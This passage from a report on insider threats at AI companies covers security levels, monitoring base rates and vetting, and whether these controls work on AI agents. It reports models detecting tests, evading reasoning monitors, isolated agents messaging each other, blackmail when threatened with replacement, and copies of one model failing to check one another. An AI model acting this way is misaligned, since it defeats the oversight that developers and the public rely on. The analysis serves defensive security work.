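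RAND also suggests limiting the total for all users to less than 1% of the model's size each year. Its suggestion of 50 accounts with a gigabyte a month each conflicts with that limit for a one-terabyte model, because it would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60%. A company would have to enforce the overall limit as well as the individual ones.

At SL4 the limit is physical, so the company might connect the machines that hold the weights to the outside world only by cables too slow to carry a whole model in a reasonable time. The experts argued heatedly about all such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

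Limits on how much data can leave the network do almost nothing to protect insights. A gigabyte can hold more than 300,000 pages of plain text, and a single page describing a training method may be the most valuable in the company. Software that looks for sensitive documents leaving the network can catch someone who emails that page to himself, but not someone who photographs the screen with his own phone or remembers what he read.

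### Logging and behavioural monitoring

Behavioural monitoring uses access logs to establish each person's normal activity and raises an alert when the pattern changes, for example when an engineer starts reading another team's files. SL3 includes these automatic alerts, and staff also check a sample of sensitive activity manually.

Even a fairly accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that Larkfield, the invented company, has 5,000 staff, five of them hostile, and a monitor that flags 80% of hostile staff and 1% of everyone else. It would flag four hostile employees and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. If Larkfield had just one hostile employee, fewer than 2% would be right. Ruth, Larkfield's whistleblower, would probably be flagged.

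A second check can greatly increase the share of flagged people who are hostile. Suppose Larkfield examines all 54 flagged people again, using a different method that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. On average it would flag 3.2 of the four hostile people and 0.5 of the 50 innocent ones, so about 86% of the people flagged twice would be hostile. However, Larkfield would then catch an average of 3.2 of its five hostile employees instead of four.

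But the two checks must be independent. If both react to late-night downloads, an innocent person who likes working at night may fail both. If the second check flagged half of the 50 innocent people, only about 11% of those flagged twice would be hostile. A better second check would use different evidence, such as where the files went and whether the person's manager had asked for them.

Running the monitor repeatedly also produces more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of innocent staff each month, it would flag nearly 570 of them at least once in a year. Suspending everyone flagged would soon leave the company short of staff. An alert should instead lead to a discreet check of the records by someone who knows the alert is probably wrong.

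Traps catch fewer hostile staff but may cause far fewer false alarms. One kind is a fake copy of the model weights on a server that nobody has any reason to open. If a developer had five hostile employees and about 5,000 innocent ones, the trap might catch 20% of the hostile staff and wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the others. It would then flag one hostile employee and an average of 0.5 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be right. These figures are also invented, and RAND reports that many experts think such traps don't work.

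#### Evidence from real cases

RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest.

Colleagues may therefore be a useful source of warnings, but the figure doesn't measure how well they detect spies, because it covers only people who were caught and convicted. Colleagues may also have come to see something as suspicious only after the arrest, and many who noticed at the time may have told nobody. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how many innocent employees behave just as oddly, since people may become withdrawn or start working at strange hours because of a divorce or a new baby.

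Suppose colleagues would report 40% of hostile people (a generous assumption) and 1% of innocent ones (another invented figure). If Larkfield used their reports as its second check, about three-quarters of the people who failed both checks would be hostile. But Larkfield would catch only 1.6 of the five hostile people on average.

The known cases at AI companies provide little evidence that monitoring catches thieves early. Ding had been uploading files for a year before Google noticed one of his uploads, and a routine check of a conference room uncovered the recorder at OpenAI. Outsiders can't calculate a detection rate because they don't know how many unannounced thefts monitoring has stopped or how many thefts it has missed.

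Monitoring can also deter insiders. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. This probably works better on an engineer tempted by money than on a trained spy who has planned for the monitoring.

### Room sweeps and exit checks

At SL3, guards search the premises for intruders about once an hour, and there is a thorough search for unauthorised devices about once a month. A recorder planted on a random day would run for about two weeks on average before the next thorough search, which might not find it. Prosecutors say OpenAI found the device behind the television after only about two days. But they also allege that Alfozan was recording throughout September. If so, earlier checks either missed what he was using or took place when it was not there.

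Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend radio sensors for the most secure facilities. These sensors can detect a hidden transmitter but may miss a recorder that stores sound until someone collects it. Sweeping an empty room also won't find a phone that someone later brings to a meeting. Banning phones in a few sensitive rooms is cheaper, and executives would have to obey the ban too.

Searching people as they leave a secure area can find drives and printed documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add these searches, including inspections of bags and clothing, at the fourth level for insights. A thief who knows about the search will try to take the information some other way, but without the easy routes he may take risks that other controls can detect.

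When someone leaves, the company can cancel their passwords, recover their laptop and review what they downloaded in the last few weeks. This should catch an engineer who takes thousands of files, as Apple accuses a former employee of doing, but not one who takes only what he remembers.

### What developers have in place

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The protections are meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect the models' weights from theft (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

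Anthropic's ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 is meant to withstand even a senior member of the research team, whereas the amended footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from ASL-3. ASL-3 therefore covers mainly unsophisticated employees acting for themselves. How many insiders that includes depends largely on who counts as sophisticated, since an engineer with the right permissions may need very little skill to copy a file.

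Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix of notes. Outsiders should not take the ASL-3 label as a promise that Anthropic will stop a spy on its staff.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Constantin reports that it has also recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Most Meta employees can't enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

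OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different rules for entry. Turnstiles can't keep an engineer away from the executives' rooms if his badge lets him through. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company has also hired from the CIA.

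OpenAI seems to have been slower to compartmentalise its digital work. Besides sharing most of its code in one repository, it used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code, NDTV reports. The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. In November 2026, after Reuters asked about employees' warnings, it announced that it was planning another internal "security sprint". The planned sprint and the transfer of engineers to security work in August suggest a serious effort, but OpenAI has not published enough about the changes for outsiders to tell how many people still have access to which material.

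Developers are also trying to hire more specialists. Revelio Labs, which tracks job advertisements, told Reuters that counter-intelligence hiring was new at leading AI companies, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had advertised more explicit roles over the past couple of years, according to The Straits Times. Insider-risk vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic have also risen. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said in the same article that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people, so a company that advertises these roles may not yet have the protection it wants. RAND thinks a company at SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of its staff, whichever is larger, which would be 250 people in a company of 5,000.

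Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If that is roughly right, most of them had only begun to reach SL3, the first level designed with insiders in mind. The estimate fits RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures that developers had not yet fully put in place, which included insider-threat programmes.

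### A thief, a saboteur and an executive

Companies can defend best against a lone insider who wants to steal the model weights. If few people can reach the weights, data can leave the system only slowly and every copy needs several approvals, he may have to recruit colleagues or spend years on the theft, and either gives the company more chances to notice. Stealing an insight is much easier. Compartmentalising information can limit how much an insider learns, but if he already knows something valuable from his job, the company can do little except give him reasons to stay loyal.

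Some of these controls do nothing against sabotage. Limits on outgoing data don't hinder someone who is putting bad data in, and an exit search won't find anything on them. RAND deliberately limited its report to theft, but several of its measures would also make sabotage harder, especially two-person approval and logs that nobody can edit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest making people in powerful technical roles take holidays and rotate their duties, so that somebody else has to do the job for a while. This might work well against a saboteur. If the training failures at ByteDance had stopped whenever the alleged saboteur went on holiday, his colleagues might have suspected him sooner.

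Executives are harder to control because many of these rules allow exceptions, and executives decide who gets them. At SL3 a senior executive is one of the people who must approve a new copy of the weights. This protects the company better against its engineers than against a chief executive who can dismiss the other approvers.

RAND addresses this more directly at SL4. The security team would have a veto, in practice as well as on paper, over decisions that could weaken security, even commercially important ones. If staff suspected that a senior official was involved in illegitimate access, they would know how to report it to someone outside the company, such as the FBI. The company would also vet its investors, who might otherwise press its leaders to cut corners. If most developers are still working on SL3, few are likely to have all of this.

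Physical limits are harder to waive than written rules. A chief executive can tell the head of security to ignore a policy, and perhaps only the two of them will know. If slow cables prevent anyone from removing the weights, the executive has to ask technicians to replace the cables, and some of them may ask why. The executive could still order it, but it would be harder to keep secret.

Vetting, access limits and monitoring would not stop a chief executive from releasing a dangerous model too early. He has passed the background check and has permission to use the system, and monitoring staff have no reason to flag a launch that he is entitled to approve.

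## Do methods made for people work on AI systems?

People designed vetting, access limits and monitoring for human insiders, who each have only one body and could lose their career or other things they value. AI developers now give models much of the access they give engineers, so they have to determine which of these methods will work on models.

Martin and Mercer think most personnel security methods carry over to AI systems. They divide these methods into checks before trusting someone, controls afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and culture. They concede that vetting doesn't transfer directly, since a model has no passport or school record. But they find an equivalent for nearly every later control, including access limits, reporting channels and automated monitoring. They suggest decommissioning in place of disciplinary action. They also admit that many personnel security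 practices have little evidence behind them, so a method could carry over and still not work well.

Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, also thinks AI developers can learn from how national security agencies vet and monitor people, as he explained in *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris puts more weight on the differences between people and AI systems. His *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* starts with how a company such as Facebook protects itself. Facebook has a very large number of users, but each needs little access, so automatic rules can stop them from doing harm whatever they type. Its engineers need wide access, so the company also relies on people to review code and approve sensitive commands. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users, and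 the company can fire an engineer it catches, or have him arrested, before he tries again.

Shlegeris thinks AI models inside a company combine the hard parts of both problems, because they need access as wide as an engineer's and may be as numerous as users. He says security staff at AI companies often picture models as outsiders working through a small, locked-down system. He doubts that models confined this way could do the work companies want from them, though he isn't certain, and some readers of his essay disagreed.

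In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They started from a Google DeepMind argument that an agent under oversight could not cause serious harm unless it was as stealthy as the stealthiest humans. As they reconstructed it, the argument assumed that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. They withdrew this assumption because it lacked evidence and because AI systems work faster and produce more than people do.

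Barrett and colleagues then compared their draft with NPSA's guidance on human insiders and found several gaps. The draft did not consider whether the agent might influence employees, make a dishonest employee more skilled, or help someone else get into RobotCorp's systems. It had left human malice to a separate safety case, so it was possible that neither would cover harm that a person and a model caused together. The exercise shows how safety specialists can overlook a danger, but because RobotCorp is fictional and its safety case is unfinished, it can't show how often agents cause harm. The comparison with human insiders was useful for listing risks but a poor guide to how well controls would work.

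A company could vet an engineer and test a search tool separately without asking what the engineer could do with the tool. There may already be a real example of this danger, as prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan used OpenAI's Codex to find out when and where executives met. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers assess motive and other risk factors for both autonomous AI and human insiders. The assessment should also cover the two working together, whether or not either knows it is helping the other.

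### How the two kinds of insider differ

| | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | One | Possibly thousands at once |
| Shared defects | Few colleagues share a hostile aim | Copies have the same weights, so usually the same defects |
| Speed | Limited by working hours and attention | Much faster, at any hour |
| Motive | Money, loyalty, grievance, fear | The effects of training and instructions, or a misreading of the task |
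| Deterrence by law | Prison, fines, lawsuits | None for the model itself |
| Life history to vet | Decades, from many sources | Training records and logs of earlier use |
| Repeating a test | A few times, and the person remembers | Thousands of times, with the memory erased |
| Access to internal workings | Almost none | Every weight is readable, but few are understood |
| Pausing or retraining | Suspending one person is cheap; changing his character is hard | Pausing a model stops all its copies; retraining can hide a problem |

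The number of copies matters mainly because they share defects. A company's 1,000 engineers all had different upbringings, and Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* describes it as very unlikely that even a tenth of a developer's staff are spies. But if one copy of a model pursues a hidden aim, others quite plausibly do too, even when they are doing different work. This also helps the developer, because investigators can rerun and study a copy they catch, whereas catching one spy may reveal nothing about the others.

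A control that detects everything can still fail if an AI agent acts too quickly for people to respond. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files over a year, which gave the company many chances to notice. An agent might finish before anyone reads the alert, so it wouldn't need to be stealthy. Barrett and colleagues list this as a serious unresolved objection to their safety case.

Investigators can look for debts or grievances that might give an employee a motive. These have no obvious counterpart in a model, and Martin and Mercer point out that specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs even in people. Barrett and colleagues avoided the question by assuming that RobotCorp's agent was misaligned and asking whether the controls would still work. This is a cautious way to design controls, but it does not help a security team predict which task will go wrong.

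Prison and lawsuits can't deter a model directly. An engineer who steals a model might lose his job and his freedom, but a model that helps him has no job or freedom to lose. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for what a model does.

A company can pause a model with a command, but the pause may be very expensive. One reader of Shlegeris's comparison imagined a team of 100 developers, one of whom keeps releasing dangerous code. The company can dismiss him and lose about 1% of its team, but if the team is 100 copies of a model, any remedy affects all of them. A manager with a launch next week would then have a strong reason to call the incident a one-off, and could keep a dangerous model in use out of self-interest.

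Retraining a model has no real equivalent among people. It might correct every copy at once, or only teach the model to pass the test that exposed the problem, as Anthropic found with some of its training against blackmail.

### When both approvers are the same model

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, requires two approvals before anyone copies the weights of its model, Heron. If each human approver has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, and the two are independent, the chance that both are hostile is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

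Suppose instead that two copies of Heron give the approvals. Heron has a 0.1% chance of having a defect that makes it approve thefts, and if one copy has the defect, so does the other. The chance that both approve a theft is still 0.1%, so the second approval adds no protection.

Both results come from the same formula:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second given first)

The last term is 0.001 for two independent people, because one being hostile doesn't change the probability that the other is, and 1 for two copies of an AI system that share the defect.

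Copies of Heron would also fail together. Among 10,000 separate pairs of people, there is about a 1% chance that at least one pair is hostile, but nearly all the others would still be sound. With pairs of Heron copies, there is a 99.9% chance that every pair is sound and a 0.1% chance that none is.

Real copies may not behave quite so uniformly. A copy told to look for theft might refuse another copy's request, which would bring the last term below 1. But Larkfield would need evidence of this before relying on it.

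Using a different model as the second approver could help more. If that model would approve 10% of the thefts a defective Heron requested (an invented figure), the chance of two approvals would fall to 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different companies check one another, much as colleagues might notice that someone is behaving oddly. But these models may not be independent, since companies train them on much of the same text.

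Barrett and colleagues would require evidence that RobotCorp's automated checks don't all miss the same things. If they do, running several checks catches no more than running one. The checks may also share the agent's blind spots if the agent helped write them. Larkfield could estimate the last term in the formula by planting harmful requests and counting how many of those that get past Heron also get past the second model.

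A human approver is unlikely to share Heron's defect but may fail to notice a theft. Suppose an honest person wrongly approves one theft in five. The chance that Heron is defective and gets a theft past this person is then about 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The one-in-a-million figure for two people counted only pairs in which both were hostile. If a hostile person can also get a theft past an inattentive colleague, that chance also rises to about one in 5,000. On these figures, replacing the second person with a copy of the same model makes the check about five times worse, rather than a thousand times worse.

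Barrett and colleagues try to make human review more independent. Two people would review each safety-relevant change at RobotCorp, and the engineer who instructed the agent could not be one of them. At first, the reviewers would not see the agent's explanation of the change, in case it persuaded them. Barrett and colleagues accept that a well-hidden flaw could still get past both reviewers.

Human review also becomes impractical as models do more work. If Heron proposes 1,000 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, one reviewer per change means 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people reviewing full-time in eight-hour shifts. Two reviewers per change would take about 62 people. Larkfield can easily require two people to approve each copy of the weights, but it probably can't have two people review everything Heron writes.

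### Why testing a model is not like vetting a person

A background check works partly because court records and former employers can show how an applicant behaved over years when he wasn't expecting to be checked. A new model has no such history, so until the developer starts using it, almost everything known about its behaviour comes from training and tests. The model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

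In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models wrote that they were being tested between 2% and 20.6% of the time. Several figures from 2026 are higher, but they come from different tests and don't form a clear trend. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests). Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

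The most recent cards also report increased evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he reports that Google's new model was also much more aware of tests, though he found it unclear how much this affected the results.

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in records of real coding work. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Developers usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in the test and badly at work. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test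 cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they guessed instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. Still, the result makes evaluation awareness harder to correct for, because a developer can't assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

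More realistic tests may help for a while. OpenAI says newer models detect smaller inconsistencies, so a setting realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next. Models can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

#### Repeating the test

A person who has taken an integrity test will remember it next time, but a developer can erase a model's memory and run the same test thousands of times with small changes. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, a developer might evaluate a model in a day. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

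Repeated testing can rule out fairly rare misbehaviour. If a model did nothing wrong in 54,000 independent simulated tasks, the developer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 18,000 such tasks. That could still mean up to about 55 incidents in a million real tasks. The estimate holds only if real tasks resemble the simulated ones. If the model recognises the simulation and behaves differently in it, running more tasks will make a misleading result look more certain.

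Developers acknowledge this limit. After the model's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cyber-security tests.

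#### Reading the model's reasoning and internals

Developers can read the written reasoning of many AI models, while vetting officers have no such access to an applicant's thoughts. Hsu and Arnesen could see from this reasoning how the models interpreted the test's purpose. It can also show whether a bad action came from a misunderstanding or a plan.

The method is weaker when a model leaves something out. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested but didn't always write this down. According to OpenAI's card, as he quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Gemini 4 Argon could often defeat such monitors when it had a reason to, but then did worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance is somewhat reassuring, since a complicated theft or act of sabotage would be a hard task, but it may not last.

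Developers can also examine what happens inside a model. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos had recognised a test without mentioning it. The company then suppressed those signs to see whether the model behaved differently. If a model behaves worse after this, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on knowing about the test. The developer learns less if the behaviour stays the same, because some of the signs may remain.

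Researchers can inspect a model's weights, although they largely can't interpret what they find. Nobody can inspect a job applicant this way, and this is the best reason to think that testing a model could eventually become more reliable than vetting a person. At present, inspection works best when researchers know what to look for.

### Which measures carry over

Redwood Research concludes that measures against spies won't be enough against models with hidden aims, but that developers can extend many of those measures. It tentatively assigns 80% to the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and 25% to the argument that models will develop deceptive aims. If both occur, it expects the models to be the more worrying problem. Although these are judgements rather than measurements, they suggest keeping the controls designed for people and adapting them to models.

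Vetting can be applied to AI systems only in a weaker form. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, which describes a model's purpose and abilities, to a CV. But the seller usually writes the card and has an interest in making the model look good. They also imagine an official body that keeps a record of models' wrongdoing, much like a criminal record. Such a body would have many incidents to record from summer 2026, but a developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone consults its record.

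A model can also change in ways that make an earlier check out of date. At RobotCorp, any change to the agent's version, supporting software or permissions would require fresh testing. Until it passed, the agent could propose code but not add it to the product. Pistillo and colleagues similarly call for continuous checks, based on how the US government already vets its own staff. Records of real work could gradually supply the history that a new model lacks. But the model needs some access before it can build that record, so the process resembles a probation period more than a background check.

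Least privilege transfers best from people to AI systems, because it doesn't depend on knowing whether a model is hostile. It may be easier to apply to a model than to a person. A reader of Shlegeris's essay observed that people would quit if they had to repeat one step 1,000 times and ask permission each time, while an agent can do so with little delay. A developer could give one agent access to code, another to test results and a third to neither.

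Shlegeris's objection is commercial as much as technical. An agent that can finish a whole project without stopping to ask for files is more useful, so competition will push companies to widen its access. Another reader guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. If that is roughly right, narrow permissions are well worth having. But nobody has measured it, and a company racing its rivals may want the remaining benefit most.

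Narrow permissions also protect less if copies of a model can pool what they know. One reader wrote that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to plan a fraud together, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Limits on access should include limits on what agents can send one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they still found a way to exchange messages. Martin and Mercer warn that a model might also ask a manager for more access, plausibly claiming that it can't finish its work otherwise. Any extra access should expire when the task ends.

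Multi-party approval fails when copies of one model approve one another's requests and share the relevant defect. It works better with a different model, if the developer has evidence that the two make different mistakes. It still makes sense to require human approval for rare decisions such as copying the weights or releasing a model. The people approving should see the original evidence as well as the model's summary of it. Otherwise two honest executives could both approve a release because the summary left something out.

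Monitoring is easier in some ways when the insider is an AI system. An employee can meet a foreign official at the weekend or rehearse a theft on his own computer, but Redwood Research notes that a developer can control much more of what a model sees and does, and a model has no private life for monitoring to intrude on. However, a model may take so many actions that a few harmful ones are hard to find, or it may spread the harm over many changes that each look innocent. RobotCorp's safety case therefore calls for examining all the agent's contributions together, although Barrett and colleagues know of no standard practice for doing this.

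False alarms also increase with the number of tasks. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 54,000 innocent tasks would produce 540 alerts. Automated systems can check most of them, but if those systems are copies of the suspected model, they may share its defects. A company also needs a way to stop an agent before anyone has read the alerts, because recording a theft doesn't recover the stolen weights. Once RobotCorp confirmed that its agent had a hidden aim, it would suspend the agent and withdraw the code the agent had contributed since the last verified version. Even so, flawed code might remain in the product from when it was approved until someone discovered it.

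Deterrence mostly fails on the model itself. Martin and Mercer propose deterring outsiders instead, by convincing them that the company would catch and expose any attempt to manipulate its models. This could also discourage employees from tampering with a model. Threatening the model might even make matters worse. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments in 2025, the threat of replacement helped provoke the misconduct, although Martin and Mercer had thought earlier that year that a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner planned to decommission it. The scenarios were contrived, but they give developers little reason to expect that threatening to switch a model off will make it behave better.

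The law can still deter the people who deploy a model. An engineer who submits a model's code under his own name has a reason to review it carefully. If the model submits the code itself, the company should name someone who answers for it and give that person the authority and time to stop it.
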